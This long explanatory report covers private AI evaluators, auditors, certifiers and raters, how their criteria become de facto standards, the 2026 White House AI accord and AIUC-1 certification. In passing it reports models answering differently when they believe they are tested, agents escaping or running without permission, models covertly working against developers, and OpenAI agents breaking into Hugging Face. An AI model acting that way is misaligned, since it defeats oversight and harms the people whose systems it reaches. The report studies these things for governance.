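# Private auditors and rating bodies as setters of AI safety standards

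## Auditors, evaluators, certifiers and raters: who they are and what they do

Private organisations examine AI companies and the models they build. Some test what a model can do, some check whether a company follows its own safety policy, and others issue certificates or publish rankings. Generally, no law requires a company to give them access or meet their criteria. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it. Yet if enough buyers, insurers, journalists or regulators act on the results, a company may have to meet the criteria anyway, almost as if they were law.

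Private inspection is far older than AI. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery and killed one person. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recounts that more than 20 entrepreneurs responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. The TÜV inspection bodies grew out of that association, and their work now ranges from cars to medical devices. Private inspection of AI is only a few years old, and the field has not settled what to call its work. When six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, they pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", wording that treats the two jobs as the same.

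### What the words mean

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions of verification, evaluation and audit. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SaferAI and AIUC, all of which appear below, so the industry has to a fair extent defined its own terms. The paper defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, AI systems or the organisations that run them. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's records, activities, technology and claims, intended to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. For audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, the paper also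 requires the auditor to have deep and secure access to non-public information.

Most writing on AI safety uses "evaluator" more narrowly, to mean an outside body that tests what a model can do or tends to do, without necessarily judging the company that made it.

To see how these roles differ, suppose that a company called Larkspur is about to release a new model. Larkspur promises in its published safety policy that it tests whether each model will help with biological weapons before customers can use it, and that only forty employees can access the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces.

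An evaluator gets the model shortly before release, sets it tasks in virology or hacking, and reports how well it did. The evaluator can leave it to others to decide whether the score should stop the release. An auditor examines the company. To check the promise about the forty employees, she asks for the access logs, interviews the security staff, and concludes either that the company kept the promise or that it broke it, for example because sixty people had access in March. She may also compare Larkspur's practices with a standard, meaning a written set of requirements that a competent outsider can check.

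A certifier does similar checking, then issues a certificate stating that a named product or company meets a named set of requirements. A hospital that wants to buy from Larkspur can ask for the certificate instead of reading the evidence behind it.

A rating body, by contrast, usually assesses Larkspur without being asked. The raters read what the company has published, may send it a questionnaire, and then give it a grade and a rank, such as a C minus and sixth place. The rating body sets its own criteria (the questions, the thresholds and the weight each question carries).

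Accreditation is recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent to do the work. The accrediting body examines the auditor or certifier, not Larkspur. Brundage and colleagues recommend that the field set up an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, with tiered certifications.

These results can all be accurate even when some are favorable and others are not. Larkspur might hold a valid certificate for its customer-service chatbot, get an alarming evaluation of the underlying model, and fail a public rating because it has never published a whistleblowing policy. A relying party, meaning anyone who acts on an audit, certificate or rating, therefore has to know which kind of examination took place. For example, the hospital that has the chatbot's certificate on file cannot learn from it how the underlying model handles virology.

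Audits of the same company can also differ in depth, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe the differences. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. At the highest, the auditor can rule out that the company deceived her about anything material. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at level 1, wanted the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Evaluators have since gained deeper access to the companies, so this picture of current practice may be slightly out of date.

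Evaluations differ in depth largely because evaluators have different levels of access. Most outside testers have black-box access, which lets them send the model questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, such as its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and the training data. Models have become good at recognizing when they are being tested, so their answers alone are weaker evidence. For that reason, Apollo Research and AVERI argue that some evaluators need deeper access, and that the minimum should include the raw chain of thought, according to *AI Radar #28* in the newsletter againstmoloch.

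There is no agreed standard for how much access an auditor needs. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, finds that there is also no standard for what a rigorous AI audit entails. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that documents alone are of little use, however many a company provides, because auditors mainly need access to people.

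### The main bodies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is probably the best-known evaluator. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022 as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and it later became independent. It studies whether AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, could escape their developers' control. Donors pay for nearly all of this work. METR says it has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free tokens (the units in which developers meter model use). It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

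Most risk assessments listed on METR's *Featured Research* page are labelled "Partnership", meaning the developer took part. Those marked as having no company involvement include tests of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. METR had its deepest access so far in early 2026, for a report on the risk of agents running without permission inside AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw non-public information about how those companies use them. One METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic to test the software that monitors its agents.

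That access involved compromises, and METR has been fairly open about them. The companies could have passages redacted, and METR showed them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to get their approval. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that the need for good working relationships with the companies affected how METR staff designed the process and how hard they pushed back on redactions.

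Apollo Research and Transluce are also evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Apollo had a pre-release snapshot of an Anthropic model in 2025, and outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that the company could try to reproduce them. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory led by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In August 2026 its researchers reported that frontier models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but it complicates the work of evaluators.

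The time evaluators get with a model can matter as much as their access to it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, agreed to have five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, NPR reports. SecureBio disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary list of minimum operating conditions for evaluators. AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

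Vals AI, a for-profit company founded in 2024, builds tests of practical work in fields such as law, finance and software. It keeps the questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The developers pay for the testing, Inc. Russia reports, and customers use the results to choose a model. Rayan Krishnan, the chief executive, compares the arrangement to a student paying the College Board to take the SAT. The comparison makes the arrangement look somewhat better than it is, because no single student provides a large share of the College Board's income.

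An arrangement in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor is usually called "auditee pays". Anthropic adopted a version of it in September 2026, when it announced that it would embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly but has said that the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in other companies as part of a separate business relationship with Anthropic.

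The main organizations in certification and audit are the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose standard is AIUC-1, and the audit firm Schellman. The main rating bodies are SaferAI, which rates how companies manage risk, and the Future of Life Institute. The institute's latest grades, in *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), included three fails.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, works mainly on how others should audit. Miles Brundage, first author of the paper on assurance levels, belongs to it. AVERI has also tried out its own method on Google's Gemini, designed to keep both the test questions and the model's weights secret, since an evaluator who reveals its questions spoils the test and a developer that hands over its weights risks losing them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), both parties first approved the code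 that would run the test, and the hardware supplied proof that only this code was running. The encrypted questions and encrypted weights were then combined inside a sealed computing environment at Google. Google did not see the questions, AVERI did not see the weights, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. AVERI's report went to Google in confidence and no safety score came out, so outsiders learned little from the test.

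| Body | Form and funding | Access | Where its results go |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit; donors, a small EU contract, free tokens from developers | Internal models and non-public information at four developers (2026) | Public reports, with some redactions |
| Apollo Research | — | Pre-release snapshot of an Anthropic model (2025) | Summary of initial findings to Anthropic |
| Transluce | Nonprofit | Conversations with frontier models | Public research |
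| Vals AI | For-profit; fees from developers, venture capital | Models that developers pay to have tested | Results for developers and buyers; questions stay secret |
| Faculty (Accenture) | For-profit; Anthropic pays | Employee-like access at Anthropic | Public findings, which Anthropic may redact on limited grounds |
| AVERI | — | Gemini's encrypted answers, without the weights | Public proposals on auditing; confidential report to Google |
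| Future of Life Institute | Rates companies unasked | Published material, such as Anthropic's Transparency Hub | Public grades and ranks |

Proxy advisory firms, an older trade outside AI, resemble AI raters in that they judge companies by criteria the companies did not choose. Pension funds and other institutional investors hold shares in many companies, each of which asks its shareholders to vote every year on directors, executive pay and other proposals. Few investors can study every ballot, so proxy advisory firms sell them recommendations on how to vote. The firms, of which ISS and Glass Lewis are the two largest, base their recommendations on published guidelines about what they will support and oppose. No law obliges a company to follow these guidelines in running its board, but a board that ignores them may face a recommendation against its own directors, sent to many of its shareholders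 at once. AI raters so far have no comparable channel to a company's owners.

### The size of the field

There are a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that has pushed for laws on independent verification of AI companies. Most are small, though money has begun to arrive quickly. METR secured commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. In all of 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions, according to a tax filing cited by CNBC. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a commitment may pay out over several years, but the growth is still steep. In October 2024, the research institute RAND announced that the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding initiative housed at TED, had committed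 about $38 million to RAND and METR together (RAND, 2024).

Vals AI raised $40 million in August 2026 in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and has grown this year from eight employees to roughly 30. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. The developers whose models they evaluate employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

METR, at least, is now limited more by hiring than by money. Barnes has said that it struggles to find enough researchers despite its funds, and its job postings have offered salaries of up to $503,000. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role it lacks. If he is even roughly right, an organisation of METR's size could not fully audit even one of the four frontier developers at which it was assessing risks in 2026.

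## What makes a private criterion a de facto standard

A body as small as METR could set a standard for companies with thousands of employees, provided that enough buyers, insurers, investors or officials acted on its judgments. Most criteria never get that far. Anyone can publish a list of questions about AI safety, and a company can usually ignore it. A criterion has become a de facto standard when four things are true of it:

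1. A private body wrote it.
2. No law orders companies to meet it.
3. Departing from it costs a company something, because relying parties use it.
4. Companies change their conduct because of it.

Who wrote a criterion and what legal status it has are usually easy to look up. The cost of not meeting it is harder to establish, because someone has to find the buyer who would not sign or the insurer who charged more, and the change in conduct is the hardest to establish.

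A criterion can meet all four conditions regardless of its quality. It could even make AI more dangerous, for example by diverting a company's safety staff to tests that reveal very little.

### Why the change in conduct needs a counterfactual

Suppose that in June a rating body starts to award points to companies that let fewer than fifty people access a model's weights. Larkspur, an imaginary developer, gets full marks because it gives access to only forty. But Larkspur cut its list to forty in January, after an attempted theft, so the rating body did not cause the change. To claim influence, the rating body would have to show that Larkspur would have acted differently without the criterion.

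Matches like this are probably common, because people who write criteria often start from what the best companies already do. The leading companies then comply on the day of publication, and their high scores mainly reflect where the criteria came from. Companies that fell short on that day provide better evidence of influence. If they meet the criteria within a year, and similar unrated companies do not, there is a fairly good case that the rating influenced them.

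Comparing Larkspur's conduct before and after the criterion's publication can also miss real influence. Larkspur might see a draft and comply before publication. Or the rating might stop Larkspur from going back to a hundred people once the scare has passed, which would affect its conduct without any visible change.

A company can also meet a criterion only on paper. If Larkspur writes a whistleblowing policy to gain a point and no manager ever reads it, the criterion has changed what Larkspur publishes but not how it treats whistleblowers. That is still a change in conduct, but a much smaller one than the better grade suggests.

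### Laws, consensus standards and mere opinions

A de facto standard differs from a legal rule in who penalizes violations. A company that fails a private criterion may lose customers, but a regulator can fine it only if it has also broken a legal rule.

European law has an arrangement that falls between a de facto standard and a legal requirement. In July 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published their first standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). It covers how providers of high-risk AI systems organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, regulators will presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding parts of the Act. The law doesn't require companies to follow the standard, because they may prove compliance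 in other ways, but much of the pressure to follow it would come from the state.

A standard written by consensus becomes a de facto standard only if companies follow it in practice. The main example of a consensus standard in AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It comes from a joint committee of two private international bodies, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National delegations of experts negotiate and vote on such standards. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems.

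Private certification bodies, not ISO, carry out inspections, and a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for those bodies since 2025. In January 2026 the UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its scheme.

AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, in several cases only for parts of their AI operations. CEPA describes the standard as AI's first global trust mark. That may describe the market accurately, since corporate customers want evidence of an outside review. It is much less clear whether the standard has changed how companies behave. A company the size of Microsoft had people assessing AI risks before the standard was published in 2023, and a certificate doesn't show which of its current procedures it adopted because of the standard. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers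 how a company manages AI and sets no limit on what a model may do, so a developer could document its decisions well and still release a dangerous model.

A criterion that nobody acts on is not a de facto standard, however sound it is, because ignoring it has no consequences and it doesn't change what anyone does. A virologist might publish the best available threshold for when a model contains too much information about pathogens, but it won't be a standard until a developer, buyer or official uses it.

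### Three cases

SOC 2, a report on how a company protects its customers' data, is probably the clearest de facto standard in the technology industry. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), a private professional association, wrote the criteria, which cover security and, if the company wishes, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A licensed accounting firm examines the company and gives an opinion. For a Type 1 report, the firm judges whether the company's controls were suitably designed as of a given date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

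In general no law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report. Large buyers ask for one before they sign, and a supplier without one may lose the sale or spend weeks answering security questionnaires. Take a start-up that has never checked which former employees can still log in to its servers. It begins quarterly checks because its first large customer insists on the report. For that start-up, SOC 2 meets all four conditions. An older supplier that has run the same checks for ten years gets a useful document and does nothing new. SOC 2 can therefore be a de facto standard in an industry without having moved every company in it. (The AICPA now also offers SOC 2 jointly with AIUC-1, which covers AI agents.)

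Suppose a rating body gives Larkspur a D because it has no whistleblowing policy, and Larkspur does nothing. If no customer, employee or journalist cares either, the rating is only an opinion. If an insurer raises Larkspur's premium because of the D, but Larkspur finds it easier to pay than to write a policy, the rating has cost Larkspur money without changing its conduct. The rating could still be a de facto standard for Larkspur's competitors if they wrote policies to avoid the higher premium.

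Two rating bodies can have conflicting criteria. One might give full marks to companies that publish their models' weights, because outsiders can then study the models, while the other gives zero because nobody can recall a published model or stop users from removing its safeguards. Larkspur cannot satisfy both. If universities choose models by the openness rating and banks by the security rating, each criterion could become a standard among the companies that sell to that group. If the same buyers read both ratings and weigh them equally, the gain from one roughly offsets the loss from the other, so the ratings may change nothing even if they are widely read, though Larkspur would presumably quote the more favorable one.

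### Do auditors set standards or only apply them?

An auditor might object that this overstates her role, because the AICPA, ISO or the company itself writes the criteria and she only checks whether the company meets them. If she finds that sixty people had access to the model weights when the policy allowed forty, she is applying a limit that someone else set.

The objection holds for precise criteria like that one, but many criteria are open-ended. Under the SOC 2 criteria, roughly, a company must restrict access well enough to meet its own objectives. The company chooses its controls, and the accountant decides whether they are enough. The criteria don't specify how often a company must review its access lists. If accountants at most large firms expect quarterly reviews, companies will do them, and the accountants will have set the working rule.

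AI auditors have more room for interpretation than this, because the subject is newer. Suppose a criterion requires "adequate monitoring" of AI agents. Someone has to decide whether catching 80% of simulated attempts to escape control is adequate, or whether 99% is needed. If three or four organisations do most of the audits and all settle on 95%, then 95% is the standard, even if nobody publishes it. So "wrote" in the first condition has to include deciding what a vague phrase means in practice.

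Auditors can also influence a company before an audit begins. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that organisations reshape themselves to be auditable. They build procedures that leave records, because records are easier to check than good judgment.

Professional rules, peer review and the risk of client lawsuits limit this discretion for accountants. AI evaluators have few such constraints so far, so the reply to the objection is stronger for them than for the accountants who write SOC 2 reports.

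### What theories of private authority predict

Political scientists have studied private rule-making for decades, mostly in forestry, climate policy and accounting. Three of their theories lead to different expectations about AI.

Jessica Green, in *Rethinking Private Authority* (2014), distinguishes delegated from entrepreneurial authority. Under delegated authority, governments give a private body a task and can take it back. For example, under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, private verifiers checked whether projects had cut emissions. Under entrepreneurial authority, a private body writes rules that no government asked for and has to persuade others to adopt them. Her main example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules for counting corporate emissions. An environmental institute and a business association developed it, and companies around the world adopted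 it. Green argues that governments tend to delegate when powerful states broadly agree and a suitable international body can oversee the work, and that private entrepreneurs step in where those conditions are missing.

Governments disagree about how to regulate AI. The EU has binding rules but has postponed some of the most demanding ones, while the United States relies on existing laws, state rules and voluntary guidance. Green's theory therefore predicts mainly entrepreneurial authority at the international level, with delegation inside jurisdictions that have passed laws. This prediction has held up fairly well so far. The Future of Life Institute grades developers without any government having asked it to, while CEN and CENELEC were asked for standards by the European Commission.

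In a 2002 article, Benjamin Cashore described "non-state market-driven" governance, in which a private scheme gets its authority from customers along a supply chain. His example was the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies well-managed forests. Environmental campaigners pressured retailers such as Home Depot, the retailers told their suppliers they preferred certified wood, and some forest owners changed their practices to keep the business. The American forest industry also set up a rival scheme.

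In AI, private criteria would therefore be strongest where a buyer has something to lose, such as a hospital whose chatbot might leak patient records. They would be weaker for harms to strangers, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, unless campaigners made buyers care about those too. The forestry case also suggests that developers who dislike an outside scheme will set up one that suits them better.

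Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, in *The New Global Rulers* (2011), focus mainly on who gets to write the text of a standard. They studied international accounting standards and the product standards of ISO and IEC, and found that supposedly technical committees favour some companies over others. A company whose existing practice becomes the standard pays almost nothing, while its rivals pay to switch. Those who learn of proposals early and present a unified position have more influence. European companies did better than American ones at ISO because national standards bodies in Europe coordinated their views, while American standard-setting was split among many competing organisations.

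If Büthe and Mattli are right, the frontier developers and the few evaluators who already work with them will write most of the content of AI safety standards, and smaller companies will bear much of the cost. CEPA expects something like this for certification, where large companies can afford to meet both the ISO and the European standard but small vendors may struggle to.

### The White House accord

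On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with the subtitle "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

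1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
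4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal and external assessors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord has no legal force. As the National Law Review points out, it contains no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance, although Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

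The third layer is nearly empty. According to the National Law Review, the accord has no provisions on auditors' qualifications or independence, testing methods, or publication of results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* likewise notes that the signatories named no common auditor or testing method. Even the phrase "operating as intended" constrains a company little, because the company decides what it intends. If Larkspur designed its monitoring to check one agent session in a thousand, and it does, an auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring operates as intended.

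Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. One might give several research groups months of access, while the other hires the consultants who designed its controls and agrees with them on a narrow scope. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, outside quality review and, where appropriate, accreditation. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and these remedies would suit firms like hers. But the National Law Review lists much the same gaps, so the criticism does not depend on her commercial interest.

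By the four conditions, the accord is not yet a de facto standard. Its authorship is mixed, since a president signed it alongside the companies. No law requires anyone to follow it, but a company that ignored it would currently face little beyond embarrassment. That could change, since according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), voluntary commitments can come to shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

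Evidence of changed conduct is hard to interpret. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November 2026. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will analyse models while they train. Depending on the task, the assessors can see model checkpoints, source code and training data, and talk to the engineers responsible.

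OpenAI wrote that this work "also" supports its commitments under the accord, which suggests it had other reasons for the work. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had endorsed the idea of embedded evaluators shortly before the accord existed. OpenAI might well have signed the same agreements without the accord. A signatory that had promised nothing before 29 September would be a better test of the accord's influence.

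The agreements show that OpenAI and its assessors settled details that had been left open by deciding what to examine. Their choices only partly match the accord. None of the four projects, as ITPro describes them, covers biological or chemical threats, although OpenAI calls the projects a first phase.

The industry may eventually fill in the rest together. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), citing CNN, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing in September a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. In October Trump created a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House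 AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In Green's terms, that would move the accord from entrepreneurial towards delegated authority. It would also let the leading companies draft the standards, as Büthe and Mattli would expect.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met members of the task force on 3 December 2026 and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, but they commit only that they "will aim" to have their board committees meet by that date.

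According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), they also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. They thus acknowledged the gap that the accord's critics had found, but the reports of the meeting mention no agreement on who qualifies as an auditor or what the auditor must test.

Oddly, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards those auditors would presumably check against. An auditor who starts in early January may have no settled criteria to apply, and would have to either wait for the company to write them or help write them.

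## How certificates gain force through buyers and insurers

The companies that signed the White House accord can help write the standards for their own audits. A start-up that sells AI software to hospitals has less say, because its customers decide what it must prove before they sign a contract.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI agent to answer patients' questions about their bills. The hospital can watch a demonstration, but it can't see how the agent would behave over a million conversations, or whether a patient could trick it into revealing someone else's records. It could send the vendor a long questionnaire, but someone would have to write the questions and judge the answers. Adding a line to the purchasing terms asking for a certificate is much easier.

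The vendor would rather pay for a certificate than lose the sale. It can then show the same certificate to every later customer, and its sales staff will probably mention it before anyone asks. The next hospital then knows that at least one vendor holds the certificate. The first hospital to ask risked finding nobody to buy from, but by the time a tenth asks, several vendors hold the certificate and that risk has nearly gone.

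Insurers can also push vendors to get certified. An insurer has to estimate how often an agent will fail and how much each failure will cost, with little history to go on. If it trusts the certificate, it can charge certified vendors a lower premium or refuse to cover anyone else. Vendors generally buy this cover by choice, although some people have proposed making it compulsory.

### The tipping point

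The numbers in this example are invented. A vendor closes 40 deals a year and earns a margin of $150,000 on each, or $6 million in total. Certification costs it $350,000 a year in fees, staff time and repairs to the product. Let *p* be the share of its buyers who will walk away unless it has a certificate. Going without then costs the vendor *p* × $6 million a year, so certification pays when

*p* > 350,000 / 6,000,000 ≈ 5.8%.

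That is about one buyer in seventeen. The other sixteen will also get a certified product, even if they don't care about certificates.

If an insurer takes $100,000 off the vendor's premium because of the certificate, the net cost falls to $250,000 and the threshold falls to about 4.2%. The threshold also depends heavily on the vendor's size. This table assumes that every vendor has the same margin per deal, certification cost and insurance saving:

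| Deals a year | Threshold without insurance saving | Threshold with $100,000 saving |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 23.3% | 16.7% |

Suppose 3% of buyers insist on a certificate. The vendors with 200 deals get certified and the others don't bother. Buyers can now insist and still choose among several large suppliers, so more of them do, and the share rises to 8%. That brings in the vendors with 40 deals. Most of the market is now certified, so a buyer who insists gives up very little choice, and the share might climb to 30%. At that point even the smallest vendors pay for certification.

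The tipping point is the level of demand beyond which each round of certification creates enough new demand to cause the next. If the share had risen only to 5% after the large vendors got certified, the process would have stopped, because the vendors with 40 deals need 5.8%. With the insurance saving they need only 4.2%, so the process would have continued. A modest discount from insurers can therefore matter a lot when demand is close to the threshold, but hardly at all when demand is far below it.

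Buyers often waive their own certificate requirements, which is one of several things that could stop the process. If half the buyers who ask for a certificate would sign without one, the vendor with 40 deals won't pay for it until 11.7% of buyers ask.

Rival certificates could also split demand. Suppose 10% of buyers insist on a certificate, but half of them want one scheme's and half want another's. Each certificate then saves the vendor $300,000 in margin and costs $350,000, so the vendor buys neither, although a single scheme with the same total demand would have been well worth the cost. If buyers accept either certificate, demand isn't split, but vendors can choose whichever scheme is easier to pass. One existing rival is Klaimee, a start-up listed by Y Combinator, which offers its own risk certification for AI agents together with liability cover.

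Buyers may also decide that an existing document, such as a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is enough. If a certified agent failed in a way that made the news, buyers might stop trusting the certificate and go back to their questionnaires.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is probably the most developed attempt to start this process for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in July 2025, with $15 million from investors led by Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was previously chief operating officer of METR. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reported that AIUC planned from the start to offer a standard, audits against it, and insurance.

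Kvist presented AIUC-1 as a "SOC 2 for AI agents". He told VentureBeat (*Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents*) that SOC 2 doesn't deal with AI, so it doesn't cover hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or the actions an agent takes in other software.

The fullest public account of the requirements comes from ElevenLabs, a certified company that develops voice AI. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 51 requirements in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. The requirements are divided into 130 controls, which are specific measures for vendors to put in place. Half of the controls are mandatory and half are optional, depending on what the agent does. A voice agent, for example, must pass tests for voice-specific risks.

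Most of the requirements concern harm to the buyer or the buyer's customers, such as leaked records, invented refund policies or offensive replies. The society group covers only cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from another certified vendor, catastrophic misuse includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that vendors can meet requirements in the safety and society groups with documents alone. The emphasis on harm to buyers and their customers fits Cashore's account of forestry, since customers have little reason to pay for tests of harm to strangers.

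Certification has four stages. AIUC and the vendor first agree on which product to examine and look for gaps, which the vendor then fixes. Next, AIUC tests the product by attacking it, and finally an auditor reviews the evidence. Limebear estimates that the process takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts for twelve months, but the vendor must pass technical tests at least every three months to keep it. AIUC can also revise the standard every quarter, so two vendors with valid certificates may have met different versions.

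In the attack stage, AIUC tries to make the agent fail. In Kvist's example, testers try to get a customer-support agent to give them a refund they don't deserve, make a racist remark or reveal another customer's data. They make thousands of attempts because an agent that refuses a request once may grant it the next time.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests across 14 categories of risk. KPMG (2026) reports more than 900 tests for aIQ Capture, an agent the accounting firm built itself. These figures show how extensively AIUC tested the agents, but buyers also need the failure rate, which neither company's public account gives. A 1% failure rate would mean about 58 failures in 5,835 tests, and whether that is acceptable would depend on whether the failures were rude replies or leaked bank details. The audit report includes pass and fail rates, so a buyer can ask for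 it.

The insurance came later than the standard. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that AIUC claimed at launch that its policies covered losses of up to $50 million and that established insurers backed them. AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs in February 2026. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes cover for data leaks and for financial losses caused by hallucinations.

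By August 2026 the certified products included Harvey, which serves lawyers; the coding tools Cursor and Lovable; and Fin, a customer-service agent. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced its certification in May. These are applications that businesses buy, and their certificates don't cover the frontier developers whose models they run on.

### Are buyers asking for it?

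Kvist's best example of a buyer's influence is Ada, a company that sells customer-service agents. He said Ada's deal with "a top five social media company" had stalled until AIUC's independent tests gave the buyer enough confidence to go ahead. Kvist was selling those tests, and he told the story in the week AIUC launched. If the story is accurate, it shows that outside testing can rescue a deal, but not that buyers require this certificate.

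Other evidence of demand is weaker. Konrad (2025) found in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?* that founders had mixed reactions to the certificate at launch. Limebear writes that vendors "may find" AIUC-1 in buyers' security questionnaires, which is cautious wording for a company with good reason to report strong demand. Zeltser says that buyers' requests would be the clearest reason to get certified, but he also recommends early certification to vendors who have had no requests, because it lets them shape the conversation about security. Some current certificates may therefore be marketing by vendors who expect demand, and it isn't possible to tell whether AIUC-1 has passed anything like the 5.8% in the example.

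In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit that promotes good security practice, began to let companies add an AIUC-1 mark to their entries in its public registry. Buyers already use the registry to check vendors' security, so this should make it easier for them to look for the mark without contacting the vendor. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada* now displays it.

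In October the AICPA, the accountants' association that wrote the SOC 2 criteria, announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. As Desai notes, it also includes quarterly retests. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

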